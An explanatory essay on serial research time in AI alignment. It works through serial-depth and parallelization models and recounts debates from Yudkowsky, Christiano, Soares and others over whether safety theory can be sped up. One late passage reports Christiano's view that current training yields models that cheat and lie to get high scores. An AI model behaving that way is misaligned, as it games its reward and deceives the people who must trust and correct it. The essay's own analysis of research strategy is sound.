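# Serial research time: whether foundational insight can be parallelized or compressed

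## What serial research time means and how it could be shortened

Serial research time is the calendar time available for work whose steps must follow one another. Some researchers hold that nobody can safely build AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work) without a theory that does not yet exist, and that such a theory grows one insight at a time, so adding people or machines cannot finish it in a few years. *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes an argument of this kind. Opponents answer that people have sometimes built deep theories quickly. They also expect automated researchers (AI systems that do research with little or no human direction) to think faster than people, which would speed up sequential work as well as adding labor. Extra years before AGI are worth more than extra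 money or staff if the theory cannot be hurried, but a late burst of machine research might be enough if it can.

### Alignment and agent foundations

The missing theory concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Some alignment work is more serial than the rest. Soares (2022) observes in *A note about differential technological development* that many people can study the behaviour of current AI systems at once, but work that needs the right concepts may have to wait until somebody finds them.

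Agent foundations, at the conceptual end, is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals and reasoning are, done in the hope of aligning advanced AI. One of its researchers, Altair (2025), describes in *Agent foundations* days spent reading mathematics, pacing and trying to state and prove theorems, during which an experiment never seemed like the next step. A commenter on the essay objects that mathematics nobody tests against humans or existing AI models may describe nothing real. The disagreement matters for serial research time because research that needs experiments may not move as fast as the researcher can think.

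One open question is how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate model of it, and any model she does build has to include herself.

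The usual method of rational choice is to work out what would follow from each available action and take the one with the best result. Suppose Emmy can pick up a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten. The probability that she takes the five is then zero, so calculating what would happen if she took it means dividing zero by zero. Reasoning by proof instead of probability can also fail. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple agent that searches for proofs about the results of its actions. Given enough time, it proves that taking the ten would yield nothing, so it takes the five. The proof is valid because the agent does not take the ten, and in logic a false premise implies anything. People make this choice easily, but their ability to do so doesn't provide a general account of what "would have happened" means for an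 agent that is part of the world.

Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into four areas but warn that all four are aspects of a single problem. If so, four teams could not simply take one area each and combine their results at the end. This is only weak evidence that the work must be done serially. To say more, we would need to know which results depend on which others.

### Serial depth and the longest chain

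Computer scientists face the same difficulty when they divide a program among processors, and they describe it exactly with a graph. Each point is a step, and an arrow runs from one step to another that needs its result. Steps with no path of arrows between them are parallelizable work, which different people or machines can do at the same time. The textbook chapter *Parallel Algorithms* defines the total work, W, as the time one worker would need to do everything alone, and the span, D, as the time along the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. For research, D is the serial depth, the amount of thinking on that chain.

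Both quantities limit the finishing time T. In one year P researchers can do at most P person-years of work, so T is at least W/P. And no number of researchers can start a step before the step it depends on is complete, so T is at least D. Together:

T ≥ max(W/P, D)

T also has an upper bound of W/P + D, provided nobody sits idle while a step is ready to begin. At any moment, either everyone is busy or someone is idle. The time when everyone is busy adds up to at most W/P. When someone is idle, every available step is already under way, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter, and this time adds up to at most D.

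Take a theory that needs 120 person-years of work, including a chain of 12 years. The two limits give the following ranges.

| Team | Finishing time in years |
|---|---|
| 1 researcher | 120 |
| 10 researchers | 12 to 24 |
| 100 researchers | 12 to 13.2 |
| 1,000 researchers | 12 to 12.1 |
| 10 researchers who think four times faster | 3 to 6 |
| 100 researchers who think four times faster | 3 to 3.3 |
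| 100 researchers who need only half the steps on the chain | 6 to 7.1 |

Going from ten people to a hundred may still help by getting the side work done, but the minimum remains 12 years. Researchers who think four times faster would reduce it to 3 years.

Unlike programmers, who can inspect the graph of dependencies, researchers discover the steps as they go, and many of the steps lead nowhere. When one person tries five approaches in turn and the fifth works, the history of the theory shows a long chain, even though five people might have tried all five at once. Some of the apparent serial depth could therefore reflect how few people were working. *Parallel Algorithm Analysis*, a set of University of Washington course notes, describes the programming counterpart, in which shortening the longest chain is worthwhile with enough processors, even if it increases the total work.

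Tools also affect how much research has to be done in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many of the tests in parallel. Serial depth therefore depends partly on the subject and partly on the methods available for studying it.

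### Amdahl's law

A better-known version of the same limit deals in shares of the work. Let S be the share that must run in sequence, and suppose the rest divides perfectly among P workers. Amdahl's law gives the gain in speed over a single worker:

speedup = 1 / (S + (1 − S)/P)

With a serial share of 10 percent, ten workers are 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred are 9.2 times as fast and a thousand are 9.9 times as fast. As P grows without limit, the second term in the denominator vanishes and the speedup approaches 1/0.1, or tenfold. The theory in the example has this serial share, 12 years out of 120. By the formula, ten people would take 22.8 years and a hundred would take 13.1. Both figures fall within the slower part of the ranges in the table, because Amdahl's formula describes a project in which the side work and the chain never overlap.

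The law takes its name from Amdahl (1967), a short article without equations by an IBM computer designer. Amdahl estimated that data-management housekeeping accounted for about 40 percent of the instructions computers executed, and that this part looked sequential. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing would be wasted unless sequential processing sped up by nearly as much. Applied to research, the same argument favors faster researchers over more researchers.

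Computer engineers often get around Amdahl's law by giving their extra processors a bigger problem, in which the serial share is smaller. This is little help to anyone who needs one particular theory by a particular date.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the law to research that people do with AI assistance. AI agents take the place of the processors, and the serial share becomes the fraction of decisions so new that a human has to make them. Liang uses this to explain why a well-known forecast has AI compressing a century of biological progress into five to ten years rather than five to ten months. On this account, a serial chain of insights connects the routine phases, and parallel work cannot compress it. The analogy is loose, because Liang treats the decisions as roughly independent, so several people could share the novel ones. The model also leaves out AI systems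 that set their own direction. It counts a decision as a bottleneck if a human must make it, but serial depth depends on whether the decision has to wait for the one before it.

### The parallelization penalty

Economists who model research seldom draw a graph. They discount the number of researchers by an exponent:

effective labour = N^λ, with λ between 0 and 1

Here N is the headcount. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls λ a parallelization penalty, and other authors speak of researchers "stepping on toes". There is no loss if λ is 1, but at any lower value, doubling the headcount multiplies effective labour by 2^λ, which is less than two. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 3/4, at which ten researchers do the work of 5.6 and a hundred do the work of 32. The loss arises because added researchers duplicate one another's work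 and wait for one another. Trammell points out that two teams writing the same paper add only one paper, whereas two factories making the same goods double the output.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes this penalty from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as a field advances. The penalty arises when many people work at the same time, while harder ideas would slow down even a single researcher working alone for a century. Both appear in historical data as more researchers for each advance, so they are hard to tell apart.

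The exponent and the longest chain can give very different estimates. At a λ of 3/4, a hundred researchers would finish the 120 person-years in 3.8 years, but if the theory contains a chain of 12 years, they would need at least 12. N^λ has no upper limit, so the formula implies that enough researchers could finish any theory in an arbitrarily short time. Trammell makes this objection to the standard growth models and proposes that, at any given time, the available methods for dividing and recombining work limit how many researchers a field can use. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also allows that extra researchers eventually have almost nothing useful to do, because progress has to wait for experiments that must run in series. The exponent is probably a fair summary of what happens when a field doubles in size, but a poor guide to the effect of a millionfold increase, which automated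 researchers could make possible.

### More, faster or better researchers

Adding researchers shortens the parallelizable work and leaves the chain alone, except where a crowd can explore several possible next steps at once.

Thinking speed is the number of reasoning steps one researcher completes per calendar day, relative to a human. Raising it shortens all work that consists of thought. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider AI that could replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. A 12-year chain of pure thought would then take about five months because of the faster thinking. The 30 copies would not shorten it further, so multiplying copies by speed to get 900 researchers would be misleading here.

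The parallelization penalty should not apply to speed. A team whose members all think thirty times faster will do the same work, including the wasted duplication, in a thirtieth of the time. If 30 copies of a researcher each think 30 times faster and λ is 3/4, applying the penalty to the combined factor of 900 gives 164 times the effective labour of one person. Applying it only to the number of copies gives 385 times.

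Faster thinking doesn't shorten the parts of research that aren't thinking, such as experiments. Trammell notes that experiments in AI research have their own serial depth, because some of their computations must wait for earlier ones, and that more hardware allows more experiments but doesn't shorten any single one. This limit would matter little in agent foundations if Altair is right about that field. But if the critic is right, the chain of research steps there includes tests against real systems, which faster thinking wouldn't speed up.

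Better researchers save time in another way, by needing fewer steps. They see sooner which definition to try, or drop a line of work before spending two years on it. Adding more researchers is a bad substitute for this skill. Tadepalli points out that the benchmark model of growth measures all research in a single unit, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to replacing one strong AI system with many copies of a weak one. Even skilled researchers cannot skip a step that the subject itself requires, and nobody knows how many such steps there are for a theory that hasn't been found yet.

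Parallelizing foundational insight means getting it sooner by adding researchers. Compressing it means thinking through the same chain of steps faster, or finding a chain with fewer steps. Someone can consistently deny that alignment theory can be parallelized and still expect automated researchers to compress it into a few months.

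## The 2013 argument that safety theory needs more sequential work than building AI

The claim that alignment theory is hard to do in parallel came from a question about economic growth. On 12 June 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked on the discussion site LessWrong whether a world whose economy grows by 1 percent a year has a better chance of safe AI than one growing by 4 percent. He tentatively answered yes in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013). "FAI" is Friendly AI, his term for aligned AI. Unfriendly AI is equally powerful, but its goals are not aligned.

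### From insight to economic growth

Yudkowsky expected the long-run future to depend on which kind of AI came first. He thought Friendly AI would most likely lose because of the serial depth of the theory of stable self-improvement that it needed. An AI that can redesign itself may do so many times, and its makers need assurance that its goals will survive every redesign. They also have to give it the right goals initially, which he called the goal transfer problem and ranked as a possible second cause of failure.

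He thought both problems were mathematical and depended on insight. People building AI without such a theory, he argued, could "cobble together lots of pieces" and would gain more from raw computing power. In a comment, he suggested that the theory might be hard to divide because keeping goals stable may require working out global properties that every subsystem has to respect. If so, a team working on one subsystem cannot know what to build until someone has found those properties.

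Economic growth matters because a richer world has more AI researchers and more computers. As an invented example, suppose unfriendly AI takes 3,000 person-years of work that can be divided perfectly among researchers, while the theory for Friendly AI takes 20 years of steps that must be done in order, and little other work. With 100 people building it, unfriendly AI arrives in 30 years, ten years after the theory is ready. If growth doubles the staff on both sides, unfriendly AI arrives in 15 years, but the theory still takes 20 and comes too late. For this sort of reason, Yudkowsky wished for a world in which unfriendly AI would arrive by default in 2055 instead of 2035.

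He anticipated the objection that economic growth also funds safety research. He replied that it funds AI research in general too, most of which he saw as pushing toward unfriendly AI. He treated other benefits the same way. A richer world might learn sooner how to make people smarter, or produce more geniuses who could work on Friendly AI, but the same advances would also help unfriendly AI. These answers all depend on the claim that work on unfriendly AI parallelizes better. Without it, growth might speed up both kinds of work equally, without changing which AI arrives first.

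He wanted to know whether a well-meaning person should take or pass up chances to help the economy grow. He did not propose slowing it on purpose, which he thought would have very small effects and often be risky. Later in the thread he framed the comparison more carefully, asking whether the prospects for Friendly AI would be better or worse if the world had reached its 2013 level of development ten years earlier, in 2003. This version holds wealth fixed and varies only the years people had for thinking.

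A reader asked for ways to make Friendly AI research parallelize better. Yudkowsky answered that he would consider trusting a very competent government with a secret project of thousands of researchers, modeled on the Manhattan Project, though he usually regarded this as politically impossible. Secrecy would let more people work on the theory without leaking ideas that could speed up unfriendly AI. He added that the project might still not overcome the required serial depth, the chain of insights that must be worked out one after another.

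### Christiano's five claims

Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, replied in the comments that the argument required five claims to all be true. He did not see how anyone could give any of them more than a 50 percent chance, and he put the chance that all five were true below 1 percent. Yudkowsky responded with his own odds for most of the claims.

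| Christiano's claim | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| Whether AI is friendly matters more than anything else for future welfare | 5:1 or 10:1 in favour |
| AI will come quite soon, and relevant work has begun | Not relevant, since even 80 years would not be comfortably long |
| A theory of goal stability mainly decides which kind of AI arrives, and serial depth is the main difficulty in finding it (two claims in Christiano's list) | Really one claim, that Friendly AI has insight-heavy problems which parallelize comparatively badly; 2:1 to 4:1 in favour |
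| A 1 percent boost to the economy this year has a non-negligible effect on how parallel AI work is | Only the direction of the effect matters; 10:1 or better |

Multiplying Yudkowsky's odds as successive conditions gives a chance of roughly one half to two thirds, though he didn't do this calculation himself. He called the claim about parallelization the weak point of the list, but insisted that the case for the opposite claim, that Friendly AI parallelizes better, was even weaker.

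He also objected to Christiano's method, because anyone can make an event look improbable by listing many requirements for one route to it and leaving out the other routes. He thought a sceptic could have made the moon landing look impossible this way. Christiano answered that he was discussing one quite specific causal route, and that such routes usually are unlikely. The alternative has no comparable list of requirements, because it covers everything else that might happen.

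Christiano also guessed that, even if the story were true, a year of 1 percent higher productivity would make the future only 0.002 percent worse. He gave the story a 1 percent chance of being true, which reduces the expected loss to 0.00002 percent. Yudkowsky replied that he needed only the direction of the effect. But growth has many other effects, and whether the total is good or bad depends on the size of each. Yudkowsky partly conceded this, writing that the main weakness of the whole argument was that growth ought to do a number of good things, some of which might outweigh the harm.

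One of Christiano's arguments was that growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do but speeds up wars and accidents by less, so a faster-growing world should go through fewer wars before reaching any given technology. When pressed for a case in which this would help with AI, he imagined somebody correctly deciding to wait instead of running a system. Yudkowsky replied that growth would only bring that decision sooner, with less serial thought behind it. They also disagreed about Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a single AI system improves itself very rapidly. Christiano gave it a fairly small probability, and they left that dispute unresolved.

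Two of Christiano's objections bear on the serial premise. He argued that even if Friendly AI needs a theory, a larger field isn't necessarily less likely to find it in time. It would be strange to say that hiring more people to work on a dam makes them less likely to understand it because one of them will stumble on an ad hoc design first. The comparison is weaker for AI, where rival groups can go ahead without waiting for the theorists. His second objection, about timing, is harder to answer. If a million extra knowledge workers appeared in 2013 and left a year later, they would change the course of AI research very little unless a large share of the relevant work was happening that year.

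A commenter posting as owencb also challenged the premise, arguing that institutions such as peer review already turn naturally serial work into parallel work and have allowed people to explore new areas of mathematics quickly. That seems right about side branches, because mathematicians who trust a published lemma can all build on it at once without each having to prove it again. But somebody still has to prove the lemma before anyone can use it, so peer review shortens the chain of serial work only where researchers would otherwise repeat or distrust earlier steps.

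### What growth does for researchers

Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, granted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that economic growth has the opposite effect from the one he claimed. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a working life. One researcher can then do in sequence work that would otherwise have been split among several, and gets further before a newcomer has to start from scratch. Her examples included robotic cars and better coffee lids, which save people time they would have lost to traffic and spills.

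Yudkowsky had assumed that a wealthier planet would have more AI researchers, but Grace saw no obvious reason why the number working at any one time should change much. The outcome of the invented race above depends on this difference. Doubling the number of researchers brought unfriendly AI in 15 years and left the theory at 20. If growth instead doubles what each person gets done in a year, including the thinking, unfriendly AI still arrives in 15 years but the theory arrives in 10. Grace accepted that growth would be harmful if it sped up other things and not people's ability to think and prepare, though she did not find it obvious that growth works this way. That description probably fits the growth of the 2010s better than she suggested, since computers became cheaper much faster than people became better at thinking.

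Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent contributor to LessWrong, accepted the conclusion at first but doubted that stable self-improvement was the harder problem. Transferring values seemed more philosophical to him, and the world has far more technical talent than philosophical talent. He also suggested that a theory of stable self-improvement might not be necessary, because an AI that knew it could not safely modify itself might design a successor with an entirely new architecture and pass its values on. This might happen only a few times.

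In the same thread, Wei Dai also gave a numerical argument for slower growth. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, and the world does 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. Unfriendly AI then arrives after 100 years with no growth, or after about 35 if both efforts grow by 5 percent a year. Either way, 100 units of the Friendly AI work will be finished by then, because the two efforts grow in proportion. This calculation doesn't assume that any of the work is serial. Growth is harmful in it because it leaves fewer years in which something else might change the ratio. Yudkowsky added that many of the likely changes would come from a movement already growing faster than the economy. Since a person could favour slower growth without believing anything about serial depth, agreement with Yudkowsky's conclusion is poor evidence for his premise.

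Tomasik reports in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* that the researcher Carl Shulman thought AI progress may be only loosely tied to general economic growth. Shulman also pointed out that prosperity and rising incomes go with stable democracy and peace. If slower growth led to wars, and wars to an AI arms race, slower growth would bring AI sooner. Another commenter had noted that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost anything could outweigh the effect of growth on it, and Yudkowsky agreed. He was less persuaded by the argument about peace, because it wasn't obvious to him that moderately lower growth leads to world wars, and plenty of rich and friendly nations were not adopting the policies he wanted.

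In a related reply to Shulman, Tomasik argues that tolerance and stability seem to come from how rich a society is, whereas Yudkowsky had asked how quickly it should get rich. If people in the Middle Ages had raced to the verge of general AI, they would have improved their institutions on the way, but without the centuries of added wisdom that waiting provided. This supports Yudkowsky's argument only if AI arrives at a particular level of wealth or technology. Events since 2013 support Shulman on that point, because AI advanced very fast while the rich economies grew at ordinary rates.

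### How early to start

None of the participants said how many years the chain of insights would take. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, published by the philosopher Toby Ord in July 2014, compares reasons for working early on risks that threaten humanity's whole future with reasons for leaving the work until later. Serial depth is a reason to start early, and an early start also avoids the parallelization penalty that comes from crowding many researchers into the last few years.

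But Ord argues that early research suffers from what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, so early work may address the wrong risk or the wrong part of the right one. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. Efforts to set a better course or recruit more people, however, might be worth ten times as much if done early.

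He was least certain about serial depth. His examples from business ran to a couple of years at most, and he didn't know how far ahead AI research would need to begin. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave roughly human-level AI an even chance by 2040. To finish by then, a two-year chain of work could start as late as 2038, but a 30-year chain would have had to start in 2010, before he wrote. Serial depth is a reason to start early only if people can tell which chain of work they need. A decade spent on a theory that turns out not to matter doesn't shorten the remaining chain, unless researchers learn from it where to look next.

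### What large trained networks changed

Christiano later moved further from the 2013 argument. In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, he appears to have rejected the claim that safety research parallelizes less well than other AI research. Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, record him saying that he had reasoned incorrectly about many things six years earlier. He used to think that an AI had to understand exactly what people want over the very long term. By 2019 he thought it would mostly suffice for an AI to respect people's short-term preferences well enough that they could still correct its course. On that view, much of the theory of human values can wait until after advanced AI exists, so less sequential work has to be finished beforehand.

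The remaining work, as he described it, was also less serial. He described one difficulty as conceptual, finding an approach to alignment that keeps working as systems become more capable, and two others as well suited to experiments. One family of experiments tests whether people could answer a very broad range of questions if they had enough time to reflect. Different teams can run many of these experiments in parallel. But the conceptual difficulty remains, and it is the kind of problem Yudkowsky had in mind.

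Of his premises, the need for a theory of stable self-improvement depends most on the AI design he expected in 2013. Such a theory suits a system that repeatedly rewrites itself within one architecture, which its designers understand well enough to prove things about. Advanced AI came instead from large networks that acquire their abilities in training, and nobody writes down their goals in a form that the theory could protect. Wei Dai's alternative, a few successive systems with values passed from one to the next, is closer to the present situation, in which AI helps to build its successors.

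The 2013 argument also treated Friendly and unfriendly AI as separate projects in a race. That fits trained networks badly, because developers can apply alignment methods to the same networks they are making more capable. An advance in training can therefore help both kinds of project. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano's approach relies largely on systems that learn, and he cares more than MIRI does about keeping aligned AI competitive with unaligned AI.

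Yudkowsky's premise about computing power has held up much better. Large trained networks depend on enormous amounts of it, although they are not the assembly of many separate pieces that he described. The problem of loading goals also remains. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) summarises lectures in which Christiano argues that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. He also expects AI to speed up AI research greatly in 2027 and 2028. But the seriousness of the problem doesn't show that solving it requires sequential work. Developers might reduce cheating through thousands of parallel experiments, or they might first need a concept of what a trained network is aiming at.

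The comparison between safety theory and building AI doesn't depend on how anyone builds the AI. If safety requires a long chain of insights and capability doesn't, anything that only adds researchers and computers to both will tend to bring dangerous AI before the theory is ready. Soares's 2022 numerical model starts from much the same idea. In 2013, Yudkowsky supported the comparison with the nature of two particular problems. One of them may no longer need solving in the form he gave it, so his odds of 2:1 to 4:1 don't automatically apply to trained networks.

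## The 2022 and 2023 models of serial steps and of researchers who do not add up

In July 2022 Nate Soares, then executive director of MIRI, quantified the serial argument in *A note about differential technological development*. He was responding to researchers who admitted that their work advanced capabilities (what AI systems can do) but defended it because it advanced alignment more. Soares argued that most such work does more harm than good because it brings AGI closer, which leaves less time for serial research, and mostly contributes research that many people could do at once.

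### Four pieces of 25 years

Soares supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. He thinks 1,800 people over ten years is more realistic, with one in ten doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take at least 25 years.

If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time for the long pieces of research, which take 25 years. A project that completes all 900 person-years of the parallelizable research but brings AGI two years closer would leave only 24 years, too few for the long pieces. Soares calls this trade "a death sentence", even though it finishes nine tenths of the work measured in person-years.

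Readers found the model unclear. One asked why the last 100 person-years did not also count as parallelizable in 25-year chunks, and noted that the five-year pieces have a minimum length too. The complaint is fair, because Soares's numbers work only if four people or teams start the long pieces at the same time. The result changes if some pieces depend on others.

| Arrangement of the four long pieces | Serial depth | Finished if AGI is 26 years away? | Finished if AGI is 24 years away? |
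|---|---|---|---|
| All four side by side | 25 years | Yes | No |
| Two chains of two pieces | 50 years | No | No |
| One chain of four pieces | 100 years | No | No |

If the pieces have to be worked out one after another in a single chain, alignment is much harder, but the case against the trade also disappears, because the theory would have come decades too late even without the loss of two years. With a 25-year chain, losing two years is fatal only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now.

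Nobody can date AGI that precisely. Another commenter asked Soares for a sense of scale, since almost everything people do shifts the date a little and other effects may matter more. Adding a range of possible dates to the model gives an estimate. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 5 to 55 years from now, a 25-year chain has a 60 percent chance of finishing in time. Moving every date two years earlier lowers this to 56 percent. That would be a terrible loss if everyone's survival depended on the theory, but hardly any single project moves the date by two years. In a later discussion, a critic of Soares guessed that progress would slow by 5 to 10 percent if the most worried fifth of capabilities researchers all left the field, which comes to 1.3 to 2.6 years over a 26-year period.

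Soares added in a footnote that having decades left would mean AGI was further off than his median estimate. If AGI arrived at his median date, then, the 25-year pieces would be unfinished with or without the trade. His argument matters if AGI takes longer than he expected, which is also when he thought humanity was most likely to succeed.

He also wrote that the parallelizable labour "is not the bottleneck", but whether that is true depends on how many people do it. One person can complete five of the five-year pieces in 25 years, so 36 people could complete all 180 while four others worked on the long ones. If only one person in ten does the job correctly, and only half the time, the parallelizable work would need at least 720 people. A reader in 2023 estimated that about 300 people were doing anything that sounded like AI safety. On Soares's discount, which counts one person-year in 20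 as useful, they would produce 15 useful person-years a year and need 60 years for the parallelizable part alone. A field that stayed that small would be better off making the trade, at least on the spread of dates above, because otherwise it would never finish the work before AGI. One commenter raised this possibility in general terms, saying that even if all the serial work were complete, humanity would lose if institutions failed to put enough people on the rest.

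Soares could reply that a 25-year piece of serial work has to start early, while people can join the parallelizable work late, when AGI is close and the problem is famous. But he doubted that the world would respond so sensibly.

### Why a theory might take decades

Soares gave his reasons in an imagined conversation with a conscientious capabilities researcher. The researcher concedes that few calendar years will remain once AGI is near, but expects many researcher-years, because the best minds and a lot of money will turn to alignment when there is a misaligned system to study. Soares answers that this would not be enough even if it happened. He expects a handful of years at most between the first rudimentary AGI and disaster, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, researchers publish too much, and computer security is poor.

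Soares argued that some ideas need one person to withdraw for several years and rework a subject's concepts. He cited general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. Other ideas, in his view, need a new generation of researchers. When a field grows up around subtly wrong concepts, its students learn enough technique from them to understand the problem but are still young enough to look at it in a completely different way. Soares quoted Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win when their opponents die. He thought that if alignment needs three rounds of this, five years would not be enough, however large the field.

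Several years of solitary work is fairly short, so most of the serial time in the model has to come from the generations. Three rounds in 25 years would mean a new generation about every eight years, and Soares admitted that 25 years felt fast to him. If each round takes 25 years, three take 75, and they have to happen in sequence because each starts from the mistakes of the one before. His strongest reason for expecting serial work therefore fits badly with a model whose long pieces run in parallel. That reason also depends on people holding on to the ideas they were taught, which automated researchers might not do.

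One reader restated the argument as a sequence. In this version, alignment has three parts that must be done in order, and each takes at least five years, so the whole takes at least 15. If AGI is 16 years away, bringing it forward to 14 is fatal. The restatement is easier to follow, but the reader attributed the five-year minimum to diminishing returns, as newcomers run out of work that others aren't already doing. Diminishing returns alone don't create a minimum, which has to come from steps within each part that must also be done in order.

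Soares placed "AI psychologizing" at the parallelizable extreme. In this work, a large number of people study an artificial mind until they understand fairly well what it is thinking. This would require comprehensible AI systems and good tools for looking inside them, and he doubted that anyone would have both in time. Much of the alignment work of 2022 lay between that and pure theory, and he expected it to be easier to divide among researchers the closer it was to observing existing models.

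Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, can include both serial and parallel work. A commenter suggested that finding the first way to interpret transformers (the network design behind modern language models) was a serial task. Once a method works, many people can apply it to different parts of a network.

Soares exempted agent foundations from his warning. He felt much better about this research even when it might speed up AI, chiefly because the progress it offered was more serial. He also thought its researchers were less likely to publish results that improved AI systems, and that mainstream developers were less likely to rush to use an idea that leaked. He still guessed that agent foundations would fail, and he did not want everybody to switch to it.

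Another reader asked whether building AGI had a serial part. If it does, only work on that part brings AGI closer, and someone who does parallelizable research on both capabilities and alignment does not reduce the time left before AGI. The reader assumed that Soares saw little or no serial work left on the capabilities side. Soares's argument depends on something like that assumption, which was also Yudkowsky's premise in 2013. Without it, the researchers he was criticizing could say that they were only doing the parallelizable part.

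### Researchers who do not stack

In February 2023 Soares gave a second reason to doubt that more people would bring the theory sooner. He said that researchers "stack" if quadrupling a team of highly skilled people lets it finish in about a quarter of the time. Alignment researchers did not seem to him to stack. Each person with the skill and drive to open up a promising line of work started a new one. He named Yudkowsky, Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy as researchers whose work did little or nothing to speed up one another's. He had also tried several ways of getting people who could lead research to lead it in the same direction, without success.

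Soares's explanation was that the range of possible approaches is enormous and most people need an intuition to guide them to make progress. Few people have an intuition that leads toward a plausible solution, and those few rarely have the same one. He thought this was a healthy way for a field to grow, but worrying for a field with a deadline.

Soares illustrated the worry with what he called a "crappy toy model". In it, every leading researcher's approach would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of work on that approach. Adding more researchers then makes no difference, because success still comes 30 years after the first one started. He added that real paths differ in length, so new people should help at least a little, though far less than proportionally.

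How much they help depends on how far the lengths differ. Suppose path lengths are spread evenly between 20 and 40 years and N researchers start together on independent paths. The chance that a given path takes longer than 20 + x years is 1 − x/20, so the chance that all N take longer is (1 − x/20)^N. Integrating this from x = 0 to x = 20 gives the expected wait after year 20, which is 20/(N + 1). So:

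expected time to the first success = 20 + 20/(N + 1)

That is 30 years for one researcher, 24 for four and 21 for nineteen. The first few additional people save several years, but later ones save little because no path is shorter than 20 years.

A commenter found fixed lengths of time odd and proposed an exponential distribution with an average of 30 years. With N researchers working independently, the expected time to the first success is then 30/N years, which is what Soares would expect from researchers whose work adds up perfectly.

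| Independent researchers | Every path takes 30 years | Paths spread evenly from 20 to 40 years | Exponential paths averaging 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 24 | 7.5 |
| 19 | 30 | 21 | 1.6 |

The exponential model gets this result by leaving out serial depth. In it, a researcher who started last month is as likely to succeed in the coming year as one who has prepared for two decades. That might describe searching for a lucky trick, but not developing a theory whose later steps use the earlier ones. Another commenter had simulated samples from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few values are far larger than the rest, and found that the best value grew roughly in proportion to the sample size. The commenter agreed that Soares's point would still hold if every attempt needed some minimum time to produce results.

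With a deadline, the average time to success matters less than the chance of succeeding before it. If research times are spread evenly from 20 to 40 years and AGI is 26 years away, one researcher has a 30 percent chance of finishing in time, four have a 76 percent chance that at least one will, and nineteen are almost certain to succeed. If AGI is 24 years away, the chances are 20, 59 and 99 percent. If it is 19 years away, they are all zero. Adding independent researchers therefore helps a great deal, but only if the shortest path fits into the available time. The high figures also depend on the paths being independent, and nineteen people who share a mistaken assumption may all fail.

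Several readers thought it more realistic to assume that most paths lead nowhere. If each path has a 10 percent chance of working, four researchers on separate paths have a 34 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and nineteen have an 86 percent chance. Under this assumption, adding researchers helps a good deal even if they never work together. For this reason, one reader who accepted much of the argument wanted the field to spread out, even if its members could have been persuaded to concentrate on two or three approaches.

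Soares thought that one or two like-minded collaborators, along with practical support, might make a leading researcher about twice as fast. In his toy model, that would cut 30 years to 15, a much bigger saving than nineteen independent researchers provide in the even-spread case.

### Whether the failure to stack is permanent

Some commenters accepted the observation but thought the situation would change as the field matured. One wrote that two research programmes both help to map the problem even when they share nothing. The first person to hear that AI might be dangerous has dozens of obvious ideas to check, while a later arrival can read why most of them fail. On this account, new researchers start closer to the solution than earlier ones did, and the field as a whole has made serial progress that no single programme contains. Another commenter compared the programmes to crews digging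 a tunnel from two sides, who cannot see each other until they are nearly through. A sceptic replied that nobody knows whether the tunnels point toward each other.

Others blamed the community's customs. One commenter argued that academics have to build on existing work, because they will have trouble publishing a known idea reinvented in a slightly more elegant form, while LessWrong tends to reward people for frameworks of their own. The commenter believed that alignment researchers could have understood agency several years sooner by building on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. If so, part of the serial time Soares observed was avoidable.

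In a longer objection, a commenter questioned Soares's standard of comparison, since hardly any large project finishes in a quarter of the time with four times the staff. A thousand people can build a nuclear power plant, but a million cannot build it a thousand times faster, and the same holds for designing chips or building an unaligned AGI. The commenter added that good researchers should expect to fail repeatedly at coordinating teams, which is a separate skill, so a few failed attempts are weak evidence. The staffing objection is serious, because a failure to stack puts alignment at a disadvantage only if capabilities research stacks better, and Soares listed examples from only one side.

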